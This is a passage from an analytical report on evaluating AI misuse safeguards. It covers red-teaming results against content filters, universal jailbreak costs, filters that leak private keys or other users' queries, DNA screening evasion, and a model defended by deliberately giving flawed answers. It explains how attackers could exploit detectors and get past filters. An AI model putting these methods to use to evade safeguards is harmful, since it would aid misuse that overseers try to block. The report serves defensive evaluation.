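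The deception can itself be detected in the model's activations. On the defended Qwen3-14B, an activation probe separated flawed answers from sound ones with an AUROC of 0.969, compared with at most 0.66 on the undefended model. The attacker needs the weights and correctly labelled answers to train such a probe. The filter Russinovich tested kept only 12.5% of the answers. Sorting answers also can't supply a correct detail the model never gives. With all the labels available, reconstruction guided by the probe yielded a usable procedure for 13.6% of requests.

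In these tests, attackers generally got less help from a defended model than from an undefended one. Total harm is harder to assess, because a procedure that fails can still injure someone. In an audit of 448 answers, 6.9% of those from defended models could have made the hazard worse, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models. People who download a modified copy for innocent reasons could also get false answers stated confidently. Russinovich hasn't released any of the defended models, and says a safe release would need stronger checks on the false answers.

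### When a detector could guide someone

A harm detector scores highest on the material its provider wants to keep from attackers. In principle, an attacker could use it to look for that material by searching for high scores instead of low ones. They would need detailed feedback, unlimited queries, and a generator that could produce new candidates in response to the scores.

Feedback can be detailed even when every verdict is a yes or no. Finding a six-digit code could take a million guesses if a checker confirms only the complete code, but it takes at most 60 if the checker confirms each digit separately.

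The score must also track what the searcher wants to know, which is usually whether a procedure works. Suppose that 5% of a generator's answers to a hazardous question are usable, and that a detector flags 90% of the usable answers but only 10% of the useless ones. The share of flagged answers that are usable is then

$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.1}\approx32\%.$$

A detector that responds only to the topic might flag 90% of both kinds. The usable share would stay at 5%, so the searcher would gain nothing.

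Filters trained on categories of request, such as Anthropic's, are probably closer to the second kind, since a wrong answer to a forbidden question belongs to the same category as a right one. Russinovich's results show that a measure of harmful compliance can be a poor measure of accuracy. StrongREJECT, an automatic grader of harmful answers, scored the defended models close to undefended ones in 14 of 16 comparisons, although far more of the defended models' answers were fatally flawed. In a test with another benchmark, FORTRESS, he falsified 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost any credit. Someone guided by these graders would have collected many answers that don't work.

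### Filters that reveal private text

A filter can help an attacker a great deal if it holds information that the model lacks. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) examined filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. Such a filter has to compare the output with a record of the training text, so a blocked passage is probably in that record and one that gets through isn't. An attacker can use this to learn what was in the training data, even where the model has memorised none of it.

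Debenedetti and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, by adding 1,000 private cryptographic keys to the filter's record. A private key is a long random string that can give its holder access to a computer. The keys were not in the models' training data, so an attacker would have had practically no chance of getting one without the filter. With the filter, they recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. In the terms used for harmful responses, $h_0$ was close to 0 and the filter raised the attacker's success rate to about 90%.

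The success rate barely changed with model size, from 90.3% at 125 million parameters to 89.8% at 2.7 billion, as one would expect if the secrets came from the filter. The filter gave no scores, but it reacted to passages of 20 tokens, much shorter than a key. An attacker could therefore confirm a key in pieces, like a code whose digits are checked separately.

The experiment exaggerates the difference from the baseline. A model trained on real keys might have memorised some of them, and an attacker could extract those without any filter. The attacker also had to know how the secret text began, although files of this kind often share a standard first line.

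Debenedetti and colleagues also tested GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant whose filter has no public specification. They inferred from the filter's behaviour that Copilot's training data ended around October 2021. The test produced some false positives, and it revealed nothing private because the training code was already public. Still, it shows that someone can learn about training data from a filter without knowing how the filter works.

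Other filters can reveal what customers have asked. Some defences keep a shared record of everyone's queries and reject a new query that closely resembles an earlier one, to catch attackers who spread their work over several accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues tested such a defence on an image classifier, using 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they hadn't. The rejections correctly showed whether each image had been submitted. A model with no shared record can't reveal another person's query, so the defence made privacy worse than having no defence. Separate records for each account would prevent the leak, but then an attacker could escape detection by opening more accounts.

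### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) examined whether AI tools that redesign proteins could defeat this screening. Thousands of redesigned variants passed undetected, and a team from several sectors then developed and deployed better detection software.

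Someone with a private copy of a screening program and a design tool could generate as many sequences as they liked and see how the program scored each one. Even so, the program would probably be a poor guide, because screening based on resemblance to known hazards doesn't test whether a new protein works. Searching for high scores would tend to lead back to sequences that experts already know about, and searching for low scores might produce a protein that does nothing. Evasion is the more serious worry, but at most it leaves an attacker where they would be if there were no screening.

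The study's own data posed a greater risk, since a record of which variants passed could save an attacker from having to search for them. The researchers therefore placed the sensitive data and software under controlled access. IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, stores the material and distributes it under a tiered system, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. The company believes that *Science*, which published the study, is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for potentially dangerous information.

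Controlled access lets other defenders check and improve the screening without making the details public, but someone has to decide which details to restrict. In proceedings from the National Academies, James Diggans, a co-author of the study, called for more formal norms on what counts as a significant information hazard. Without such norms, one team might publish a detail that another would restrict.

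### Limiting what a detector gives away

A detector can leave its owner worse off than having no detector if it contains valuable information that the model lacks and its visible reactions disclose that information. Filters built on private training text or on other customers' queries fit this description. So would a detector trained to recognise which hazardous procedures work, which is a good reason to keep its scores from anyone who can generate candidate procedures. An ordinary harm classifier on a provider's server mostly contains information about what the provider forbids, which users can largely learn from the provider's published rules.

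Replacing scores with yes-or-no verdicts makes a search slower, but it wouldn't have stopped the recovery of the private keys, which needed only those verdicts. Having the filter react only to longer passages would help more, because an attacker would have to guess more text at once to get a confirmation. But the model could then repeat shorter pieces of its training data.

The better a provider can link accounts, the more query limits help. At 1,000 queries a day, one account would need 340 days to make 340,000 queries, but 100 accounts would need less than four. Comparing queries across accounts would help the provider spot an attacker who uses many accounts, but visible rejections would then expose other customers' queries. Silent flagging avoids that problem. Another possible remedy, which Debenedetti and colleagues suggest but didn't test, is to reject a query only after a random number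 of similar ones, so that a single rejection reveals less about any earlier query.

Restricted access suits screening data and specialised detectors, which only a limited group of defenders needs, but it can't protect a filter that has to respond to the public. For filters on memorised text, a provider can instead remove private keys and similar secrets from the training data before building the model or the filter's record, so that the filter can't reveal them.

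## Comparing a defended system with an undefended one

A filter that lets 0.5% of attacks succeed may be excellent or useless, depending on how many would succeed without it. Studies compare filters with different alternatives and define success differently, so similar results can measure different things.

### Three baselines

Only the undefended baseline, the same model without the safeguard, can show whether a safeguard does more harm than good.

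A provider deciding whether to upgrade needs to compare the new safeguard with the old one on the same model. This comparison wouldn't show whether the two safeguards are better or worse than having none.

The third baseline is the best help an attacker can get elsewhere, such as from textbooks, another company's model or an open model with its refusals removed. Comparing a release with this baseline shows how much it adds to what attackers can already do.

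Suppose an attacker completes 30% of harmful tasks with an unfiltered model, 6% with an older filter in place and 2% with a new one. If $s$ is the success rate with the provider's model and $s_e$ the rate with the best alternative elsewhere, an attacker who can switch freely gets

$$\max(s,\,s_e).$$

If $s_e$ is 10%, either filter reduces the attacker's success from 30% to 10%, so the upgrade makes no difference. If $s_e$ is 1%, the upgrade cuts success from 6% to 2%. The baseline $s_e$ also changes over time. If a new open model raised it to 25%, the provider's filter could reduce the attacker's success by at most five percentage points. The maximum is only a rough guide, because some attackers don't know the best alternative and others combine several sources.

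None of the filter studies below measured the third baseline. Even the first is ambiguous, because a commercial model without a filter has still had training to refuse. Sharma and colleagues separated the two by rerunning a random tenth of the prompts from their human red-teaming on different versions of the system:

| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No refusal training, no filters | about 16% |
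| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input filter | 2% |
| Refusal training and both filters | 0.5% |

On these prompts, the filters cut the success rate 28-fold, and refusal training hardly changed it. The 16% success rate is surprisingly low for a model that refuses nothing. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters, so even an unguarded model often gave little harmful detail. Attackers facing no filter would have had no reason to do this, so the 14% probably understates what they could get from the unfiltered model, and the comparison probably understates how much the filters help. A fair test lets attackers choose the best attack for each system.

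### Evasion, pass rates and end-to-end success

The evasion rate $\varepsilon$ leaves out attempts that draw no harmful response, so it is the better measure of the filter. The end-to-end success rate, $h\varepsilon$, counts those attempts as failures and is the better measure of the whole system. If an attack draws a harmful response 2% of the time and the filter misses half of those responses, the evasion rate is 50% but the end-to-end success rate is 1%.

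A third measure can look like either of these. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested complete pipelines, in which a filter checks the prompt, the model answers, and the filter checks the answer. The study, published in the *Findings* of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, covered ten attack methods, seven models and six filters, using 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics.

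The main measure is the pass rate, the share of all harmful prompts for which the filter flags neither the prompt nor the answer. This includes prompts that the model refused. In one automated attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 17% of prompts drew a harmful answer without a filter, and 57% passed OpenAI's moderation filter. Many of the exchanges that passed must have been failed attacks with nothing harmful in the answer, so the higher figure doesn't show that the filter tripled the attacker's success. One attack on Qwen2.5-7B had a success rate that rounds to zero, yet 27% of its prompts passed the same filter.

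The two published figures still limit what the end-to-end success rate $S$ can be. If $A$ is the success rate without a filter and $P$ the pass rate, then

$$\max(0,\,A+P-1)\le S\le\min(A,P).$$

For the attack on Llama-2, $S$ could be anywhere from 0 to 17%. The same attack succeeded on 98% of prompts against Mistral-7B, and 13% passed Llama Guard, so $S$ must be between 11% and 13%. The pass rate is therefore a less reliable estimate of end-to-end success the more often the unfiltered attack fails.

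This also casts doubt on one of the study's conclusions. Xin and colleagues found higher pass rates on two Llama models that resisted most attacks, and inferred that the attacks that succeeded were harder to detect. But a model that refuses more often gives the output filter fewer harmful answers to flag, which would raise the pass rate even if the successful attacks were just as easy to detect.

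The researchers' main conclusion is that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack they tested. One of the six filters, Prompt Guard, also flagged every harmless prompt, which makes this conclusion less reassuring. The results are more useful for filters that can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the prompts contained no jailbreak, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 caught 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, while Llama Guard caught 96% and wrongly flagged 6%. Under attack, o3 usually let through less than 5%, but it took about 260 times as long as Llama Guard to check each exchange. Ordinary traffic would probably cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a history of bomb technology.

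### A missing control for the secret mark

For a filter that leaves the model unchanged, removing the filter gives the undefended baseline directly. A secret mark is harder to assess because the provider also fine-tunes the model. Aremu and colleagues did include a comparison without a monitor when they tried attacks developed on a marked Mistral model. The paper's results table confirms that the low rates from that test are end-to-end rates:

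| Attack family | Harmful, original Qwen | Harmful and unflagged, marked Qwen | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates, first family | 19.3% | 4.6% | 24% |
| Templates, second family | 11.6% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Templates, third family | 24.2% | 13.2% | 55% |
| Automated search | 31.7% | 0.5% | 2% |

The mark looks extremely effective against the automated search and only moderately effective against the third template family. But the two systems differ in two ways, because the marked Qwen has had extra training and also has a detector. The total reduction splits into two parts:

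$$h_0-h\varepsilon=(h_0-h)+h(1-\varepsilon).$$

The first part is the change in how often the model writes harmful answers, and the second is the share of attempts that the detector catches. Aremu and colleagues report $h_0$ and $h\varepsilon$ but not $h$, so we can't tell from the table how much each part contributed.

For the automated search, if the training left the number of harmful answers unchanged, the detector must have missed only 1.6% of them, although it missed 37% to 68% in the paper's other tests of this attack. If it missed 37% again, the marked model must have written harmful answers to only 1.4% of prompts, and the training would account for about 30 of the 31 percentage points. That would also be odd, since the training penalises changes to the model's output. Attacks prepared on another company's model may be easier to detect on Qwen, but the published figures don't show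 whether that explains the result.

For the third template family, the detector probably missed over half of the harmful answers, because the attackers had kept only prompts that evaded a detector of their own. If it missed only 34%, as it did when the attack took no account of monitors, the same calculation puts $h$ at about 39%, well above the original model's 24%, which would mean the training had made the model more compliant.

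The comparison lacks a control in which the marked model runs with its detector switched off. Adding it would take almost no extra work, because it only requires counting all the marked model's harmful answers, flagged or not. If $h$ were above $h_0$, the provider would know to change the training.

The fall from 31.7% to 0.5% is a fall in how often an attacker would get a harmful answer without the provider noticing. It doesn't mean that users got that many fewer harmful answers, because with silent flagging they still receive the flagged ones.

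The right denominator also depends on where the attacker's attempts fail. In the test with four surrogate keys, the paper's end-to-end success rate is 0.6%, or 6 of the 1,000 original candidates. But an attacker would discard most of those candidates on their own computer and send the provider only the 16 that passed their checks. The 0.6% therefore indicates how much computing an attacker needs, while the 38% success rate among those 16 indicates how often a prompt that reaches the provider will go unflagged.

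### Tests of Anthropic's first filters

Sharma and colleagues tested their filters with generated prompts and with people. In the automated test, attacks on chemical-weapons topics succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training alone. With the improved filters, the rate was 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement.

The 86% baseline is much higher than the 14% from the human red-teaming prompts, although refusal training was the only safeguard in both cases. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers chose the prompts. For the automated test, they kept only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model without safety training, so the attack success rate on that model was 100% by construction. They also set a lower bar for success. An answer had to cover a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answers, including at least two harmful ones, whereas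 the human test required half of the unguarded model's score. Neither baseline measures how often jailbreaks normally succeed on Claude.

For the human test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Each attacker tried to find one method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the attackers spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,200 to 7,400 hours.

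None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Nine answered more than six. When full detail was required, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, compared with over 30 on the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

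The grading probably made the attacks look more harmful than they were. Many of the best reports earned points with long or vaguely related answers that covered the expected topics without being very useful. But the prototype was too strict for real use, so the test didn't show that a practical filter can resist this kind of attack.

Anthropic tested a more usable version in a public demonstration in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people tried to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The demonstration made attacks easier in some ways, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker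 could learn only by trying the instructions, and because Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week.

Partial success may be worth little to an attacker who needs every step of a long procedure. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical attacker who has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step, a figure based on their most successful red-teamer. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all $N$ of them is $0.6^N$, or about 0.6% for ten steps. The independence assumption favours the defender, because a universal jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on the others. An attacker can also retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere.

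### Thirteen vulnerabilities and one

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers attack all four of their systems. Their comparison is with an older safeguard, and they used the unguarded model only as a standard for grading answers.

To grade an answer, language models first turn an unguarded model's answers into a list of key points, the rubric, and then count how many of those points the new answer contains. Cunningham and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it reaches half the unguarded model's score. An attack that does this on more than five of eight target questions is a high-risk vulnerability. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the counts on the assumption that vulnerabilities occur independently:

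| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.87 | 1.0–3.2 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.1–3.2 |
| Cascade of two language models | 569,000 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.3–2.1 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.01–2.8 |

The final system's rate is just over a quarter of the first generation's, but it rests on one discovery. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to yield

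$$198{,}000\times\frac{13}{695{,}000}\approx3.7$$

vulnerabilities. If $X$ is the number found and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare independent events, then

$$\Pr[X\le1]=e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx12\%.$$

A system no better than the first generation would therefore produce one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the older rate raises this to about 15%. If the red-teamers had found nothing, the chance at the older rate would have been only 2.5%, so the single discovery makes the result look much less convincing. With one discovery, the test would have needed about 254,000 queries to bring the 12% down to 5%.

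There is better evidence that the three newer systems as a group improve on the first. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, or 0.81 per 100,000. If all four systems were equally vulnerable, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time. All three read the response together with its prompt, so their lower rate supports the case for exchange classifiers. They also refused less production traffic than the first generation, so the improvement didn't come from refusing more.

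These calculations probably understate the uncertainty. Queries aren't independent, because one person may send thousands of variations on the same idea, and a skilled participant may find several related vulnerabilities. The number of queries is also a poor measure of how good the attacks were.

The four tests differed in other ways too. The first-generation system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 mattered much, because earlier work had shown that the filters largely determine how well the whole system resists attack. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants practice questions with their rubrics. It also raised the maximum bounty to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only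 some of the questions. The practice questions should have made attacks easier to find. But the lower payments may have discouraged people from reporting attacks that answered six or seven questions, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

The results for complete success are harder still to compare. Four attacks on the first-generation system answered all eight questions with at least half the unguarded model's detail, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the single exchange classifier did so, after 100 hours. The bounty programmes for the last two systems produced no such attack, but experts working outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for the two-model cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the paper doesn't report a comparable attempt on it by those experts.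 Their success against the cascade is a good reason to read "no universal jailbreak found" as a result that applies only to the attackers who tried and the time they spent.

### What an attack costs in capability

An answer that gets through may be less accurate than one the model would give freely. If $u$ is the probability that such an answer is correct enough to use, the attacker's useful success rate is

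$$h\,\varepsilon\,u.$$

A filter can lower $u$ without catching anything, by forcing attackers to use methods that make the model perform worse.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much ability Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks of a kind that had got past first-generation filters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, the model answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 49% under the first attack and 32.3% under the second. Guessing gives about 25%, so the lowest score is close to that of a model with no scientific knowledge. An attacker would presumably choose the first attack, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that attackers could probably find new ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

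Earlier work suggested that this loss of performance might be lasting. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which gave the effect its name, found losses of up to 91% for some attacks. The loss was no smaller in more capable models and had no clear relation to how often an attack succeeded. However, a few attacks consistently preserved the model's performance.

Newer evidence suggests otherwise. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five biology benchmarks. More capable models lost less performance, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the attacks when allowed to reason at length. At least one attack that can get past deployed safeguards caused no meaningful loss. Performance still tended to drop on questions that require a lot of reasoning and on tasks with many steps, though the multi-step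 tests were preliminary.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. The 2026 study covers only one company's models and uses harmless biology questions in place of dangerous ones, but it is the better guide to current systems. Its results suggest that the fall from 74.2% to 49% on Opus 4 would probably be smaller on a newer model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* concludes that developers shouldn't count on capability loss when arguing that a model is safe to release, unless they have measured it for the particular model, attack and task.

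The same attack can cause different losses on different systems, which complicates the comparison with an undefended model. An attacker can pick whichever jailbreak preserves the most ability when there is no filter, but a filter limits them to jailbreaks that evade it. A test that runs one fixed attack on both systems misses this benefit of the filter, because $u$ is then the same for both.

### Fixed prompts and attackers who adapt

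A static test runs a fixed collection of attacks, usually gathered before the filter existed. An adaptive test lets attackers keep changing their methods to beat the defence. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they are useful for checking that an update hasn't broken something, but their results can be very misleading about how a filter will perform against a determined attacker. Defences with near-zero failure rates in their original tests have often failed most of the time once attackers tailored their methods to them.

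The way researchers collect attacks can also bias a comparison between two filters. Suppose a developer records 100 attacks because they got past filter A, then tests filter B on them. Filter A catches none, because the attacks were selected for getting past it. If B catches 60, it looks far better, but attacks selected for getting past B would make A look better. Recording every attempt, successful or not, reduces the bias, though people attacking A will still have concentrated on its weaknesses.

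The best version of Cunningham and colleagues' probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks in the recordings they used to choose its design. Recorded attacks are reasonable for comparing designs, but they can't replace the later tests in which people attacked the finished system. The 1.4% may also be too low even for those recordings, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped if the filter flagged it at any point in the answer, no matter how much of the answer had already appeared.

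Xin and colleagues' results have a similar limitation. They note that few of the attack methods they tested were designed to get past filters. Their pass rates are a fair estimate of what happens when someone tries a published jailbreak on a filtered system, which probably describes a lot of real misuse. The rates aren't an estimate of what happens when someone with time and skill sets out to beat a particular filter.

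Adaptive tests have the opposite weakness, because a failure to find an attack may only mean that the attackers were unskilled or gave up too soon. Testers should report how much time, access and feedback the attackers had, as well as how often they succeeded. A success rate near zero is much stronger evidence that a defense works if it stays there as the attackers' effort increases.

### From test results to a decision

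The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed a five-step process for judging safeguards against misuse. After stating the requirements, the developer describes the full set of safeguards. These can include measures that stop harmful behaviour in the system, such as an output filter; measures that keep attackers out, such as closing accounts; and measures that maintain the protection over time, such as updating the filter after a new jailbreak. Testing the filter alone may therefore underrate the safeguards as a whole.

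In the third step, the developer gathers evidence, which may come from red-teaming, fixed datasets or automated attacks. The institute recommends that outside organisations collect some of it or review what the developer has collected. The developer then plans regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can invalidate old results. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify claiming that the safeguards meet the original requirements, preferably with outside reviewers checking the argument.

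These steps don't include a threshold for an acceptable test result. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes one way to set one, which the institute developed with Redwood Research and other collaborators. The developer uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort an attacker would need to get past the safeguards. It then puts that estimate into an "uplift model", along with the results of tests of what the AI system can do and assumptions about who might misuse it. The model estimates how far the extra effort would deter real attackers and how much risk would remain.

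This kind of estimate needs all three baselines. The undefended model shows how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, and the older system shows what an upgrade adds. The alternatives available elsewhere affect how many attackers would put in the effort at all. The estimate's accuracy depends on its inputs, and some are hard to measure. For example, it is much harder to measure how many attackers would give up after 30 hours than how long a paid red-teamer takes to succeed.

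The institute's example also updates the estimate after release, for instance through a continuing bounty programme. If attackers find jailbreaks faster, the estimated risk rises, and the developer has to improve the safeguards or change the deployment before the estimate passes the agreed limit. Under such a scheme, the experts' universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's cascade would count as new evidence about that system, even though the original bounty programme found none.

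## What filters are worth for security

The security value of a filter is the harm it prevents, plus the cost it imposes on attackers, plus the misuse it helps the provider discover, minus the burden on legitimate users:

$$V=H+C+D-B.$$

The first three terms overlap unless we define them carefully. If a filter makes a jailbreak take so much time or money that an attacker gives up, the benefit belongs in $H$, and $C$ covers only the time and money spent by attackers who carry on. $D$ covers later harm that the provider prevents by closing an account or repairing the filter after a flag. Nobody can measure all four terms in the same units, so the formula is mostly useful for spotting what a claim about a filter leaves out.

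### The price of a jailbreak

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. How much that matters depends on how long the easier model took, since 40 times ten minutes is less than seven hours, while 40 times ten hours is ten working weeks. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

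FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers, has estimated the cost in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested the flagship models of four companies between late June and mid-July 2026. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

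Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues ran an attack on all 72 requests in a domain only if it had succeeded on at least half of an initial eight and then at least half of another 24. They call an attack universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, of 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
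|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The 75% threshold keeps a few ambiguous requests from deciding the result, and it picks out methods that an attacker could reuse. But a method that works on 70% of requests counts as a failure, even though it could be quite useful to someone with a single goal. The threshold is also harder to reach than it looks, because the automatic graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people had labelled. If the misses had fallen evenly, a method that worked on 90% of requests would have scored only about 69%. The misses were probably uneven, since hundreds of attacks passed, but the counts for Grok and Gemini are more likely to be too low than too high.

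The dollar figures are for an attacker who tries the random attacks one by one, drops any that fails on most of eight requests, and tests the rest on about 100 requests until one proves reliable. The estimate multiplies the price of a request by the expected number of requests, and corrects for attacks that are near-copies of each other. Timm and colleagues assume the attacker already has the tools, so the estimate leaves out the cost of building them. They therefore regard the figures as a good guide to which model is harder to jailbreak, but not as absolute prices for attackers without those tools.

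The researchers could give only a lower bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If three in every 1,000 random attacks worked, a test of 1,000 would still find none about 5% of the time. From such reasoning, they conclude with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak in any one domain would cost at least $14,200, if one exists. This bound is less reliable than the measured prices. It is the same for both models, and it doesn't change if the attacker skips the eight-request check, even though the published formula implies that the check should cut the cost of testing hopeless attacks to about a thirteenth.

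The bound also applies only to the kind of attack FAR.AI tried. Timm and colleagues excluded methods that repeatedly query the live model and use its responses to improve the attack, because running them on so many requests would have been too expensive. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stall. The test is therefore good at identifying weak safeguards but much less informative about how strong the best ones are.

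### Other tests of GPT-5.6 Sol

Experts given more help got quite different results when they attacked GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks such as developing exploits, and they appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. Before releasing the model, OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

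These testers could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that judged each response, and they saw the filters' labels in real time. According to OpenAI, real attackers have none of this, so the test comes close to the worst case for a readable signal. OpenAI reports no test in which the same experts worked without the labels, so it's unclear how much the labels helped. FAR.AI's result can't serve as that comparison, because its attacks never adapted to the model.

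The same contrast appeared with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The institute developed a universal jailbreak for it in six hours, The Decoder reported, while FAR.AI found none. After FAR.AI's tests, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mentioned a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Gleave runs FAR.AI and helped write its leaderboard report, so he evidently doesn't take the zero in the table to mean that no such jailbreak exists.

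OpenAI measured a filter's effect with the attack held constant, which is rare. The company used over 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, then tried the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed without a jailbreak. The safeguards cut this to 10.0%, and to 0% after OpenAI adapted them to that attack.

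Long tasks give a filter many chances to intervene. If a task takes 100 steps and the filter checks each independently, an attacker who completes 10% of tasks must evade about 98% of the checks. A filter that is nearly useless against single questions could therefore still stop most long attacks. A universal jailbreak weakens this protection because a method that evades one check is likely to evade the next.

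### Attackers who go elsewhere

An attacker who fails with one model can try another, as Timm and colleagues point out. For help that several services can provide equally well, the attacker pays only the lowest price:

$$c_{\text{attacker}}=\min(c_1,c_2,\dots,c_n).$$

For chemical threats, FAR.AI put the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Anthropic made Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak, the cheapest jailbreak would still cost $102, but that minimum would triple if SpaceXAI made Grok as expensive to jailbreak as Gemini. A better filter on an already well-defended model is therefore useful mainly for protecting capabilities that other models lack.

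For biology, by contrast, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. But attackers can also use open models instead of hosted services. To build its answer key, FAR.AI bypassed an open model's safeguards and collected its answers to all 360 requests. This shows that attackers can get detailed answers to such requests without facing a commercial filter. FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so they don't prove that the open model is as useful as a leading commercial one.

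The UK AI Security Institute cites outside estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the best closed models. On that estimate, a strong filter on a new closed model keeps its most advanced abilities from most attackers for about half a year, until open models catch up. That delay can help a lot in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the time to find and repair weaknesses. It helps less with hazardous knowledge that stays dangerous for decades.

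Not every attacker will switch to another model. Suppose that 100 people would try to misuse an unfiltered model and 30 would succeed. A strong filter stops all 100, but 60 of them move to a weaker model, where 20% succeed. Twelve people then succeed instead of 30, so the filter prevents 18 successes. If all 100 switched, 20 would succeed and the filter would prevent only 10.

When a filter drives attackers elsewhere, the provider also discovers less of their misuse. An attacker who meets a visible block on a closely monitored service may move to one that keeps no records, or to a model on their own computer. A silent flag avoids driving the attacker away.

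### Three true alarms among ten thousand

Most people who use a chatbot have no wish to harm anyone, and this makes alarms hard to interpret. Take a million exchanges of which ten are harmful, and a filter with a 1% false-positive rate and a 68% evasion rate, the secret mark's rate against the automated attack. It flags 32% of the ten harmful exchanges, or about three, and 1% of the other 999,990, or about 10,000. If $\pi$ is the share of exchanges that are harmful, the share of alarms that are true is

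$$\frac{\pi(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi(1-\varepsilon)+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}\approx0.03\%.$$

Someone reviewing these alarms would look at roughly 3,000 harmless exchanges for each harmful one. Reviewing all the alarms at five minutes each would take over 830 hours.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% leaves 100 false alarms. But the provider normally has to raise the threshold to do this, and the filter then misses more:

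| False-positive rate | Evasion rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | 3.2 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01% | 68% | 3.2 | 100 | 3.1% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0% |

Even in the second row, which assumes that the stricter threshold has no drawbacks, about 97 in 100 alarms are false. The review is still practical because it would take less than nine hours. An automatic block is harder to justify when so many alarms are false, unless a missed exchange would do very great harm or the block would inconvenience the user very little.

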